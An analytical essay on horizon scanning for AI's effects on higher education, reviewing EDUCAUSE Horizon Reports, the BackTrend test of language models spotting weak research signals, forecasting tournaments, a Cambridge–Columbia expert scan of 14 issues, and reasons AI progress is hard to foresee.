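The forecast for adaptive learning changed even more. Campus Technology's *3 Ed Tech Trends Stuck on the Horizon (and Why)* reports that since 2015 the expected time to adoption had shifted back and forth between a year or less and four to five years.

The essays mostly attribute the delays to conditions in universities. In the essay on gamification, Bryan Alexander pointed to budget cuts after the 2008 financial crisis and to the amount of work involved. A game that simulates Israeli–Palestinian politics suits a class on that subject and hardly any other, so lecturers have to find and test games for each course. Adaptive learning was expensive too, and it didn't fit degrees organised around fixed terms. The panels seem to have judged what a technology could do for students and given too little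 thought to who would pay for it and who would do the work.

However, three essays are too few to establish the report's overall record. EDUCAUSE chose technologies that had been slow to arrive, and it didn't publish a count of hits and misses across all old editions. Grajek told Young that the value of foresight lies in recognising that every choice is a bet on the future, not in perfect prediction. That defends a scenario well, but "two to three years" is a prediction, and colleges may have made purchases because of it. She also said the report wasn't designed to surprise people. If so, it was closer to a survey of expert opinion than to a horizon scan.

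### What the Horizon Report expected of AI

EDUCAUSE's *2019 Horizon Report* (2019) put artificial intelligence two to three years away and virtual assistants four to five. Those estimates look quite good now, given that OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. But "artificial intelligence" is such a broad heading that almost any progress would have made it look right, and it gave universities no reason to think about essays in particular.

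The April 2022 edition was the last before ChatGPT. It no longer gave adoption windows and instead listed six technologies and practices that its 57 panellists expected to have a significant impact (EDUCAUSE, 2022). Two were about AI. "AI for learning analytics" meant using AI to make sense of institutional data, and "AI for learning tools" meant products that students use themselves. Neither heading was generative AI, which is software that produces new text or images on request. According to Wally Boston's *AI-Powered Technologies and Practices in Higher Ed*, the writing tools that the panel highlighted were assistants that give students feedback on their work.

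The panel also had the wrong idea of how AI would arrive. The edition, as quoted in Campus Technology's *6 Technologies and Practices Impacting the Future of Higher Education* (2022), predicted that students would encounter more and more tools "powered by the institutions' maturing AI capabilities". It warned that many leaders, teachers and students might not be ready for them, and the panel gave AI learning tools its lowest score for how receptive people would be. Students could open ChatGPT in a browser without waiting for their university to act, whereas this worry would have been sensible for software that a university buys and asks people to use.

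People who followed AI could describe its use in student writing before ChatGPT made the issue famous. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model that could write passable essays, had been available since 2020. In July 2022, *AI in Writing Class* (2022), a Stanford working paper, discussed four roles that AI could play for student writers, including ghostwriter. A month later, Education Week (2022) reported on how teachers might let students brainstorm with GPT-3 and then write their own essays. Both came out slightly too late for the panel's April edition. Even if the panel had warned universities in April, they would have had only about seven months before ChatGPT's release.

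Generative AI was hard to foresee. Downes gave the 2022 edition a "surprise factor of exactly zero", and he was right that its list was too safe. But the more interesting trends he wished it had covered were the metaverse, web3 and the decentralised learning economy. None of these has changed universities nearly as much as generative AI, which his list also missed.

The next year's edition had a section on generative AI, but universities already knew about the technology by then. EDUCAUSE (2023) introduced the section by observing that AI had "taken the world by storm".

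The report has since moved closer to horizon scanning in the strict sense. EDUCAUSE (2026) added a section, "signals of change", on early examples of practices that have not yet spread. Information Literacy's *Horizon Report 2026* (2026) lists the five areas covered, including new uses of AI, AI governance and trust, and attempts to improve the return on the cost of a degree. The reviewer did not find them very surprising. The reviewer also notes that the new edition has no alternative scenarios. The 2022 edition had four (growth, constraint, collapse and transformation), and the 2025 edition still used them.

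A section on faint signals suits a horizon scan better than a list of well-known technologies. But without adoption windows, nobody will be able to tell in 2030 whether a signal was late. EDUCAUSE could compensate by recording now what it would count as growth for each signal, and asking a later panel what the 2026 edition left out.

### Can software find weak signals?

Software can process far more text than any panel can read, and it avoids the risk of panel members promoting their favourite subjects. Automated monitoring of animal and plant diseases has already led governments to act. But Wintle and colleagues point out that most online search methods depend on the right keywords, so the searcher needs some idea of what to look for. This is a serious problem for exploratory scans, though a minor one when monitoring a known oyster disease.

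AI systems built on large language models might get around this, since they can summarise a field without a list of keywords. In *BackTrend*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how well such systems find weak signals in AI research. They worked backwards from ideas that had already succeeded, to avoid waiting years to see which ideas would.

The researchers began with 25 research topics identified in a 2024 report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, such as large language models and machine unlearning (making a trained system forget particular data). For each topic, they collected papers from 2019 to 2024 and used a language model to extract the problems and methods mentioned in the earlier abstracts. They then calculated the share of the topic's papers that dealt with each problem or method each year. A problem or method counted as a weak signal if its share started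 low, kept growing until 2023 and then reached at least 1.2 times its previous peak in 2024. Because an idea's name often changes as it matures, the 2024 share was based on papers that cited the early work, whatever they called the idea.

These rules left 125 candidates. Two members of the research team checked them by hand and kept 66, made up of 34 problems and 32 methods. One of the 66 was the retrieval-augmented language model, which looks up documents before it answers. Seven of the 25 topics had no valid signals, so even a perfect search of this kind would have found nothing for them.

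The team then gave seven AI systems the name of each topic and asked what its weak signals had been between 2019 and 2023. Three systems answered from memory, two received a selection of relevant papers, and two could run their own searches. All were supposed to use only evidence from before the end of 2023. Each had to give at least ten answers, most confident first. An answer counted only if it named the same specific research topic as a validated signal, though the wording could differ.

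The researchers reported the results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a system gives ten answers and one matches one of four validated signals, its precision is 10 per cent, its recall is 25 per cent and its F1 is about 14 per cent. F1 is high only when both precision and recall are high.

The best system, DeepSeek-R1, had an F1 of 10.1 per cent, a little under a third of the highest possible average, which was about 33 per cent if no two answers matched the same signal. The maximum was this low because systems had to give ten answers for each list, however few validated signals it contained. The researchers scored problems and methods separately, which gave them 30 lists with at least one validated signal, and 16 of those lists had exactly one. A system that found that one signal would have an F1 of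 only 18 per cent, because its nine other answers would count against it.

Coverage, a form of recall, is a fairer measure here because it doesn't penalise wrong answers. It is the share of validated signals that appeared among a system's first ten answers. DeepSeek-R1 again did best, with 18.5 per cent, but even it missed more than four-fifths.

Zhou and colleagues sorted the errors of one system, GPT-5.4, into four types. The examples below are invented, and use the retrieval-augmented language model as the right answer:

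- **Topic drift** is an answer about a neighbouring research question, such as how to make language models refuse dangerous requests.
- **Granularity mismatch** is an answer at the wrong level of detail, such as "more accurate language models".
- **Lexical near-miss** is an answer that sounds right but means something else. "Language models for document retrieval" uses nearly the same words, but it means using a model to improve a search engine instead of using a search engine to improve a model.
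- **Coverage failure** is finding one part of the answer and missing the rest. A system might name retrieval but none of the other ten validated signals for large language models.

Human panels make some of the same mistakes. The 2019 *Horizon Report* listed "artificial intelligence", which was the wrong level of detail, and the 2022 report listed "AI for learning tools", which had arguably drifted off topic.

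Some of the systems' answers that were scored as wrong may have been right. The researchers took 100 answers that matched nothing on the validated list and asked two people whether each was a defensible weak signal for its topic. One accepted 57 and the other accepted 49. The systems' true precision is therefore probably higher than their scores, although an answer can be defensible without having grown as the validated signals did.

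More searching helped only up to a point. One of the systems that ran their own searches covered 6.6 per cent of the signals with no searches, 18.2 per cent with up to eight rounds, and 10.4 per cent with no limit on searching.

### What a test built from hindsight can show

The systems tested in *BackTrend* did not produce good results, even though their task was easier than real scanning. They were told which topics had become important, whereas someone scanning in 2021 would have had to guess that large language models deserved more attention than hundreds of other subjects. Some systems' answers may also have drawn on events after 2023, since their training data included later material. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this would have raised the scores.

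In other ways the test may be too harsh. Scores depend on matching one particular list, which the researchers built from rules about publication counts, and slightly different rules would have produced a different list. No people took the test either, so the results don't show that people are better at this than machines. A panel of AI researchers might have covered half of the signals or done worse than DeepSeek-R1.

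The test also leaves out the false alarms that a real scanner would face. Its selection rules removed ideas that looked just as promising in 2023 but then stalled, so all the validated signals kept growing in 2024. Growth in the number of papers is also only one kind of importance. A product or an accident can matter a great deal to a university before it has much effect on research abstracts.

None of the seven systems is among the strongest available at the end of 2026. Newer ones may do better, but *BackTrend* gives little basis for guessing by how much, because generally more capable systems didn't reliably score higher. DeepSeek-R1, from 2025, beat the newer GPT-5.4 on all but one measure, where it was slightly behind.

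### Answering a question and finding one

AI systems do far better when someone else supplies the question. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI forecasting bots and people predict the same events. Typical questions in its spring 2026 tournament were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by 15 March. A team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots both answered 99 of the questions. The bots scored −1.25, where zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means the people were more accurate. In the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −20.03.

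The gap was even smaller in the summer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26, which is far too close to zero to show that either team was better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. But in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and bots, a bot was in first place on 20 August. A year after arguing that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, de Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that he now thinks they are close. He works with a company that makes forecasting bots.

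The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* points the same way. It compared AI systems with superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the systems were compared with an estimate of how those people would do now. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the Metaculus results, where people and AI systems answered at the same time.

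These scores can't be compared directly with those from *BackTrend*, because the tests used different systems and scales, and only Metaculus had human competitors. The tasks are also very different. Metaculus's standard prompt for its own bots contains the question, background, the exact rules for deciding the answer and a summary of recent news. Someone has already decided that the subject is worth asking about, chosen a date and ruled out ambiguous outcomes. The bot has to weigh the evidence and give a probability, and it gets a score within a few months.

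A scanner has none of this help. The possible subjects are practically unlimited, and the important one may not have a name yet. Some good forecasting habits may also make scanning worse. The Metaculus prompt includes a reminder to bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound advice for forecasting Tesla's deliveries, but a scanner who followed it would discard most weak signals.

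In April 2022, a good forecaster could have reasonably estimated the probability that at least a quarter of undergraduates would use AI to draft coursework by the end of 2023. EDUCAUSE's 57 panellists could probably have made a decent estimate too. But someone had to think of the question first, and the panel was considering software that universities would buy.

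## What did a scan of AI and higher education find?

In 2025, SJ Beard, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, and Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia, asked a panel of experts which neglected effects of AI might transform higher education. *A Horizon Scan of AI and Higher Education*, by Beard, Roehrick and colleagues, describes the 14 issues the panel chose. Otero, a Columbia economist who took part, dates the paper to April 2026 on his website.

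*Exploring AI's Role in Higher Education* (Wang, 2025) describes a March 2025 workshop at Columbia where participants had already asked whether universities would have to reinvent themselves by 2035. Beard and Connelly wanted to look that far ahead because most research on AI in education dealt with immediate problems, and even that research was limited. Only a few dozen experiments had measured how AI affects learning, and most of them had fewer than 100 participants and lasted less than a semester. Universities also take years to revise their courses, so one that waits for good evidence will respond late.

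### From 72 issues to 14

The panel had 27 members according to the paper, but its appendix lists only 26. The organisers wrote a briefing on where AI might be heading, with five scenarios to stimulate ideas, and published it as *Background Briefing and Five Scenarios for Higher Education in the Age of Transformative AI* (2025). "Transformative" means that AI would irreversibly change most important areas of life. The scenarios differ, which should have kept the panel from settling on one future. But reading about transformative AI before submitting ideas may also make people less likely to propose issues in which AI falls short of expectations.

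Like the organisers of the 2017 bioengineering scan, they framed one topic at five levels to show members how broad an issue should be:

1. Regulating generative AI
2. Regulating generative AI as a writing aid
3. Agreeing norms for its use as a writing aid
4. Agreeing those norms through university writing courses
5. Adding a generative AI module to Columbia's own writing course

The scan's organisers wanted issues between levels 2 and 4, a wider range than the bioengineering organisers had allowed, so the final list includes both broad and narrow issues. "Equity gaps in access to AI literacy" affects nearly every student in the world, while another entry is about whether universities provide one particular kind of software.

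Each member then investigated ten issues and judged how likely, distant and novel they were. The organisers used principal components analysis, a statistical method that combines several related measurements into a few, to separate the issues on the horizon from those already well known.

Suppose, for example, that issues rated as unlikely also tended to be rated as distant and novel, with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of ratings. The first component would then give equal weight to unlikelihood, distance and novelty, and account for two-thirds of the variation in the ratings, since (1 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.67. Issues with a high combined score would be speculative, and those with a low score would be familiar and imminent. This is a quick way to sort 72 issues, but each issue had only two or three investigators, so one unusual opinion could change its score a lot. Universities most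 need to hear about issues that are both imminent and unfamiliar, but these would get middling scores.

As well as using the statistics, the organisers held two workshops on Zoom in September 2025. Ten people at one workshop discussed the issues under 11 themes and looked for connections. Sixteen people at the other discussed the most speculative issues, those that had divided the investigators, and those that might need to be removed, merged or rewritten. The organisers then cut the list to 40, and members privately scored these for importance and for when they would matter most.

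| Stage | Issues left | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting issues | 72 | 21 people |
| Survey and workshops | 40 | 18 in the survey, 22 at one or both workshops |
| First responses to the final survey | 31 | 11 people |
| All responses to the final survey | 14 | 17 people |

Beard and colleagues used the IDEA protocol but changed the questions between rounds. They asked about likelihood, timescale and novelty in the first survey, and about importance and timescale in the last, so nobody can tell whether the workshops changed anyone's mind about how important an issue was.

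Dropping novelty as a criterion in the last survey probably had a larger effect. The organisers had tried to remove immediate concerns that already had plenty of attention, but the panel could still give top marks to any familiar problem that remained, and several did well. Teachers had discussed AI as a ghostwriter since at least 2022, and the final list has two entries about students losing skills because AI does their work.

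After the first 11 responses, the organisers cut the list from 40 issues to 31 to save the remaining six members some effort. The early cut probably did little harm. For example, if an issue had an average standardised score of −0.4 after 11 responses and needed 0.2 to make the final list, the other six people would have had to give it an average of 1.3, which is possible but unlikely. The risk of wrongly dropping an issue is greater if the late respondents had something in common, such as a demanding job running a university. Giving each of them a different random selection of 31 issues would have saved as much time without removing any issue early.

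### The 14 issues

Beard and colleagues list the issues in the order the panel expected them to appear. They did not rank the issues by importance because this would have made small differences in the scores look meaningful.

| Within five years | After more than five years |
|---|---|
| Students risk their privacy, reputations and careers if universities don't provide "sandboxes", or protected places to experiment with AI | AI learning companions become students' main educational relationships |
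| Students don't learn basic skills because they hand mental work to AI | Universities design and assess whole degree programmes instead of separate modules |
| Poor universities and overworked staff struggle to use AI well, which may lead to further decline | Persuasive AI tools influence vulnerable learners on a large scale |
| Students follow "shadow curricula", learning from AI outside formal teaching | Educators lose their influence over learning to AI systems |
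| Access to AI literacy and customised tools is unequal | Universities compete with AI-native providers |
| Personalised AI offers the individual tutoring that educators have long wanted | AI puts an end to the physical campus |
| People lose their mastery of core academic practices | Students need to learn how to help reduce existential risk |

Shadow curricula, learning companions and the loss of educators' influence overlap, since all three are about students turning to AI for guidance they used to get from people. Merging them would have made room for two other subjects. A couple of entries are recommendations more than developments. Programme-wide course design, for example, is something a university might choose to do, and it would be reasonable even without AI.

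The entry on sandboxes is the most practical. Students already use commercial chatbots whatever their university tells them, and they may give away personal data or break rules they didn't know about. Columbia has since taken a step in this direction. Its IT department recommends the university's licence for the AI model Claude over individual subscriptions, for security and privacy, according to the student news site Bwog. That may protect students' data, but it won't help a student whose lecturer considers the same use of AI cheating.

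The panel described an AI tutor that would have much more information about a student than a chatbot does. It would combine a general AI model with the course's lectures and textbooks, the student's whole learning history and their career plans, and it would be available at any hour. Several tutors could also set up a study group for their students. The evidence for such large hopes is slight. Beard and colleagues cite one recent study in which a well-designed tutor helped students learn and motivated them. They acknowledge that tutors would raise questions about staffing, but they don't mention doctoral students' teaching work.

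### Decline, and the end of the campus

The issue about poor universities is a feedback loop. A university that is short of money can't give its staff time to learn about AI or redesign their courses. The staff become defensive and find it harder to work with students on how to use the technology. If AI also reduces the university's income, the university has even less time and money for the next problem. Beard and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the American Association of University Professors, which found that academics used AI for academic tasks mainly because they were overworked, but that introducing it added to their workload.

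The conditions for such a loop exist in England. *New choices* (2026), a pamphlet from the higher education think tank HEPI, describes accelerating financial difficulty and widespread restructuring. But universities had money problems before AI, so a feedback loop isn't needed to explain them. Stronger evidence would show that universities with weak finances made poorer use of AI than others and then lost more students than their finances alone would predict.

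A more radical idea is that campuses could disappear. Universities justify their campuses by the access they give to experts, laboratories and other students. AI tutors and virtual laboratories could weaken that case, especially in the United States, where living on campus is expensive. If campuses closed, students would lose chance meetings, practical work and the friendships through which many find a career and form their character, and towns would lose an institution that unites their residents.

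Beard and colleagues are suitably cautious about this one. They note that neither free online courses nor the pandemic, when most teaching went online, had much effect on campuses. Many students still prefer to study in person, although attitudes to remote learning are improving.

Research by Sebastián Otero, one of the panel's members, and two colleagues suggests that a campus could shrink even if it offers the better education. They studied online degrees in Brazil. According to *Sebastián Otero*, ProMarket's page about his work, these degrees lowered prices and helped people who needed something cheap or flexible. But they also reduced the supply of in-person courses and drew young students away from in-person options that would have been worth more to them. The study wasn't about AI teaching, so it is only an analogy. It suggests that asking whether AI can match a good seminar is too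 narrow a test, because the seminar can close if enough students choose a cheaper alternative, even a worse one.

### Existential risk as a subject to teach

The last issue is the only one about catastrophe. Beard and colleagues argue that AI, nuclear weapons and climate change increasingly threaten humanity's survival, while universities still prepare graduates for a stable world. Most students specialise in one discipline and train for a career. Few learn to think about complex systems, reason ethically when they don't know what will happen, or work with other people to govern shared dangers.

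There is a good case for teaching these things, but the entry starts from a danger and proposes a response, while most of the others identify an early sign of change. Its place in the group beyond five years is also odd, because a university that wants such graduates in the early 2030s would have to begin now. If it took two years to approve a new three-year degree and admitted students the following autumn, its first students would graduate about six years after it decided to create the degree. Beard and colleagues seem to accept the need to start early when they call timely reform increasingly critical.

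The entry covers existential risk only as a curriculum issue. It doesn't cover what a university should do if its own researchers develop dangerous AI, or how it would keep operating through a severe disruption caused by AI elsewhere. These questions are harder than deciding what to teach, and they would involve different people.

### What the authors take from the list

Beard and colleagues see the issues as connected. If students keep learning basic skills now, more people will later have the expertise for academic work and the critical thinking to resist persuasive AI. Good personalised tools might also make it easier to design a degree as a whole, because teachers would know more about how each student was doing across courses.

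Beard and colleagues also argue that AI forces educators to explain why a method of teaching or assessment matters, which many have never had to do. They want educators to start from educational problems and fit AI around them, rather than look for places to use it. They think people debating whether AI will respect human values neglect the question of whether it will replace human relationships. They also stress that AI is arriving in universities where money is short and many teachers have insecure jobs, so its effects will depend on those conditions as much as on the technology.

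They hope clearer educational aims would relieve many fears about AI, such as the loss of critical thinking. That seems right for designing an essay or exam, but it is much less convincing for the poor university in the feedback loop, where staff may know exactly what they want to achieve but have no time to do it.

### Who chose the issues

Everyone on the panel agreed, from the first anonymous survey on, that AI was already transforming higher education. Beard and colleagues were surprised that nobody took the opposite view, even as a devil's advocate, and they acknowledge that people who give up their time to discuss AI are likely to think it important. They could easily have invited a dissenter, since their paper cites academics who consider AI in education over-hyped. They could also have asked a panel member to argue that view, as the organisers of the 2020 bioengineering scan did.

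A sceptic would probably have been most useful on specific claims, such as that students want an AI companion as their main teacher, or that many would give up campus life to save money. It was still reasonable to doubt these claims in 2026, though by then it was hard to maintain that AI didn't matter to universities.

The panel also came from a narrow range of institutions and countries. Nine of the 26 people named in the appendix worked at Columbia or Cambridge, including Cambridge's publishing and assessment arm, as did eight of the 17 who completed the final survey. Everyone came from the UK or the USA, so the panel had no first-hand knowledge of places such as China, where the government is already bringing AI into universities quickly. Three members came from Pearson and Amazon, which both sell to universities.

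The people who dropped out before the end were not typical of the rest:

| Speciality given in the appendix | On the panel | Completed the final survey |
|---|---|---|
| Education research | 10 | 8 |
| AI research | 7 | 2 |
| Private sector | 6 | 4 |
| Education leadership | 3 | 3 |

AI researchers therefore had some influence on the long list and at the workshops, but very little on the final scores. This may help explain why most of the issues concern teaching. By a rough count, 11 of the 14 are about what students learn or how they use AI, and the other three are about the university as an institution.

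### What the list leaves out

Research is the largest gap in the list, given how much of a university's money and staff time it takes up. It appears mainly as a skill people might lose. The list doesn't cover how a university should hire scientists or equip laboratories if AI systems do much of the research.

The issues about decline and competition cover finance only in general terms. The paper's introduction describes a more specific danger. If AI removes the entry-level jobs that graduates usually take, a degree may seem less worthwhile and enrolment could drop sharply. That would matter more to most universities than shadow curricula, but it isn't one of the 14 issues. The panel may have left it out because they thought it was too well known, as the 2017 bioengineering panel did with some extreme risks.

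Security gets even less space. The list covers students' privacy, but not attacks on university networks or the theft of research. The computer security expert Bruce Schneier attended a workshop but did not submit or score any issues. The list mentions AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, only in passing in the entry on programme-wide design. Carrigan's *Do we need a horizon scanning infrastructure for AI in higher education?* includes students' use of coding agents among the developments that universities will have to cope with. The list's only reference to the environment is a mention of climate change under existential risk, whereas EDUCAUSE included sustainability in its 2026 scan.

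The list is also hard to act on. It gives no probabilities, although the first survey covered likelihood, and it groups together all issues more than five years away. A university planning a building would want to know whether the campus might empty in eight years or in thirty. No entry specifies a decision that should change, a person who should watch the issue, or a trigger for reopening a decision. Beard and colleagues wanted to start a discussion among educators and researchers, and it's fair to leave planning to a later stage, but a university that adopted the 14 issues would still have nearly all of the planning to do.

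### Longer-term issues that had begun by late 2026

The panel placed competition from AI-native providers, institutions built around AI from the start, among the issues more than five years away. Beard and colleagues expect such providers to offer courses that are cheaper, faster and more focused on skills than ordinary degrees. Large employers that no longer trust university grades might set up apprenticeships with technology companies. Some universities might merge or close, while the most prestigious could recover some income by endorsing the new courses. Beard and colleagues write that the market could change dramatically if accreditation systems began to recognise AI-driven providers.

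Times Higher Education's *Degree-awarding powers for new provider with AI-taught courses* (2026) reports that England's regulator gave the London School of Innovation degree-awarding powers in March 2026, six months after the workshops and before the paper came out. The school may be the first institution in the world with a national regulator's approval to teach degrees using AI tutors, according to Future Campus' *Masters students to be taught with AI in UK* (2026), and it planned to start with six master's programmes that June.

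The approval is limited, however. The regulator, the Office for Students, assessed the London School of Innovation for taught courses up to master's level in a few fields such as computing, engineering and business. Its register of such decisions, *Degree awarding powers*, lists the school's powers as time-limited. The school describes its teaching as AI-led learning with one-to-one support from human academics, so it still needs staff.

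The American company Maestro Education Group entered the market by acquiring Bottega University in Utah in December 2025 and renaming it Maestro University. The university's homepage claimed that its technology and adaptive tutoring could "outperform traditional universities". In a July 2026 letter, the Distance Education Accrediting Commission ordered the university to show why it should keep its accreditation and to provide evidence for that claim (DEAC, 2026). Another accreditor had just decided, subject to appeal, to revoke the accreditation of Maestro College, which the group partly owns.

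DEAC complained mainly about the owners' record and misleading statements to students, so the case is weak evidence on whether AI can teach. *The AI College* (2026), an investigation by the American think tank New America, found widespread frustration among students at a school that had replaced instructors with a chatbot.

In September 2026, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced an academy to prepare young people for an economy with AI. *Silicon Valley AI Academy Seeks 'Main Character' Students* (Palmer, 2026) reports that it will be unaccredited and charge as much as an Ivy League university, although *'We believe in college'* (Roytburg, 2026) says the first class will pay no tuition. The academy will compete with universities in a sense, but its high fees and lack of a degree make it very different from the cheap, efficient courses the panel had in mind.

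The new providers have obtained funding and, in some cases, official approval, but none of this evidence shows that students are leaving universities in large numbers. Maestro's troubles suggest that accreditors can still hold a competitor back.

Whether the panel expected these issues too late depends on what it meant by five years. The published list has them "emerging" after more than five years, which was wrong for AI-native providers. But according to the appendix, members estimated when each issue would become most important, which could still be in the 2030s. Other issues in the same group had also begun. Beard and colleagues write that educational tools already use persuasive AI to keep students motivated, and that AI feedback is changing where students look for guidance. A university that put off all seven longer-term issues until 2031 would act too late on at least three of them.

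## Why is advanced AI harder to scan for than earlier technologies?

The Cambridge and Columbia panel may have expected some effects of AI to arrive later than they did, and forecasters with excellent records in other subjects have made the same mistake. AI is also harder to scan for because its effects reach many fields at once, outsiders can't see some models, experts' forecasts differ by decades, and some of its dangers are already well known.

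### Forecasters expected slower progress

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts about AI, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

Todd's forecasts were bolder than most, but AI still outpaced them on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI. The hardest can take a specialist days. The best systems scored under 2 per cent when the test came out in 2024. In August 2025, Todd predicted 32 per cent by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. AI systems reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. AI researchers underestimated progress by even more on a related question. In December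 2024, more than 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but AI solved one in September 2026.

Todd thinks part of his mistake was to measure progress in percentage points. If a score starts at 2 per cent and doubles at regular intervals, the first three doublings add 14 points in total and the next two add 48. A panel that saw a score rise from 2 to 4 per cent would probably have ignored the change, although by this reasoning it was as big a step as going from 20 to 40.

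Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly, which would leave a scanner with no early signal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, gives the example of language models that became much better at adding large numbers once prompted to work step by step. But some apparent jumps may result from how the abilities are scored. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models under the researchers' direction, cites work in which the jumps became smooth improvements when answers were scored more finely than right or wrong.

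Even a careful review of AI can go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues published a review based on evidence from before December 2025. They wrote that AI could complete software tasks that take a person about 30 minutes, with an 80 per cent success rate, and that this length had been doubling every seven months. At that rate, AI would take about 18 months to reach three-hour tasks, but according to Todd, it reached them in April 2026. Beard and colleagues published their scan about seven months after its workshops, long enough for the task length to double even at the rate Bengio and colleagues reported. Sarma and colleagues conclude that annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms society in the late 2020s.

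Some forecasts of AI progress have been close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. The survey's forecast was 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test but fairly close on several others.

In a 2022 tournament reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters put the chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and experts in the field put it at 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. But participants overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they didn't underestimate every technology. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a formula that extended the current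 trend. A scan panel could easily compare its own opinions about timing with such an extrapolation.

A university could keep a yearly panel and update a few fast-moving issues more often. Rapid progress on AI tests doesn't make a whole scan obsolete, because other issues, such as students' preference for living on campus, change more slowly.

### One advance can change many fields

Issues raised by AI are harder to treat separately because one advance can cause several of them. In the 2026 conservation scan, the panel could treat appetite-suppressing drugs and the cable that military drones leave behind as separate issues because nothing linked them. But as Bengio and colleagues point out, an AI system that writes useful code can also help to write malware. If AI agents became much more reliable, they could take over problem classes, do students' coursework, replace graduates in entry-level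 jobs and attack a university's network. A scan might list these as four issues for four different committees to read, even though they would all result from the same advance.

Listing issues separately makes it easy to underestimate the chance that they all arrive together. Suppose five issues each have a 30 per cent chance of arriving within five years. If they are independent, the chance that all five arrive is about 0.2 per cent. If they all depend entirely on one advance, it is 30 per cent. The expected number of arrivals is 1.5 in both cases, so a planner who only adds up the entries won't notice the difference. The chance that none arrives also rises, from 17 to 70 per cent. Real issues fall between these extremes, but a university that has set aside enough money and staff for one or two could still have to deal with all five.

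One way to show the common cause is to ask how each issue would develop under different rates of AI progress. Bengio and colleagues include four scenarios from the OECD:

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, but unreliably | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | The work of a useful assistant, with little ability to learn new skills | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
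| Progress continues | Many professional digital tasks that take people a month | Computer chips under Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Cognitive work at or above human level, with physical work mostly still behind | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The first scenario assumes progress stops after 2025, so a stall would now have to start later and from a higher level. The scenarios still help to sort the 14 issues in the Cambridge and Columbia scan. In all four scenarios, students could fail to learn basic skills, because they can already hand much of their work to AI. The end of the physical campus is much more plausible in the last two.

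Earlier technologies such as electricity also changed many fields, and AI doesn't affect every field at once. Bengio and colleagues report that software developers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of release, while healthcare AI systems that match human diagnosis in research often need another three to five years before widespread use. Experts disagree about how far recent gains in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer, will carry over to other work. Separate entries for each effect are therefore still useful for judging when it might arrive, as long as the scan also records what the entries depend on.

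### Companies use their best models before the public sees them

Horizon scanners in health care can follow a new drug through years of clinical trials. An AI model doesn't have to go through a comparable public stage, and its developer can use it for months before releasing it. OpenAI, for instance, reported spending six months on safety work and other preparation before it released GPT-4.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that companies have strong reasons to keep some uses of their best systems private, since automating scarce expertise gives them an advantage over competitors. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked researchers what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who answered clearly, half expected companies to keep the models internal, and a fifth expected a public release.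 One participant suggested companies would sell cheaper, weaker versions and keep the full model for themselves.

Developers already release some models only to selected customers. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* lists several from the first five months of 2026, including Claude Mythos and a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) says that the public usually learns what a model can do around the time of its release, and that it is unclear whether companies assess internal systems the way they assess released ones.

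On the other hand, companies like to advertise their progress. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), collects several recent disclosures. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. METR, an independent evaluator, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. METR's finding is more useful for horizon scanning, because AI companies have an incentive to exaggerate how much AI contributes to their work.

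Competitors catch up quickly once a company releases a model. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average. The comparison leaves out unreleased models, so it can't show how far ahead companies are internally. But it suggests that a university should expect a capability on sale today to be available within months in a form whose safeguards users can remove.

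This secrecy matters fairly little for teaching, since students can't use an unreleased model. It matters more for research and graduate jobs, because a company could use such a model to overtake a university's laboratory, or to do work for which it would otherwise have hired graduates.

### Informed people disagree about the dates

Early in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Rapid progress in mathematics was an important reason for the change.

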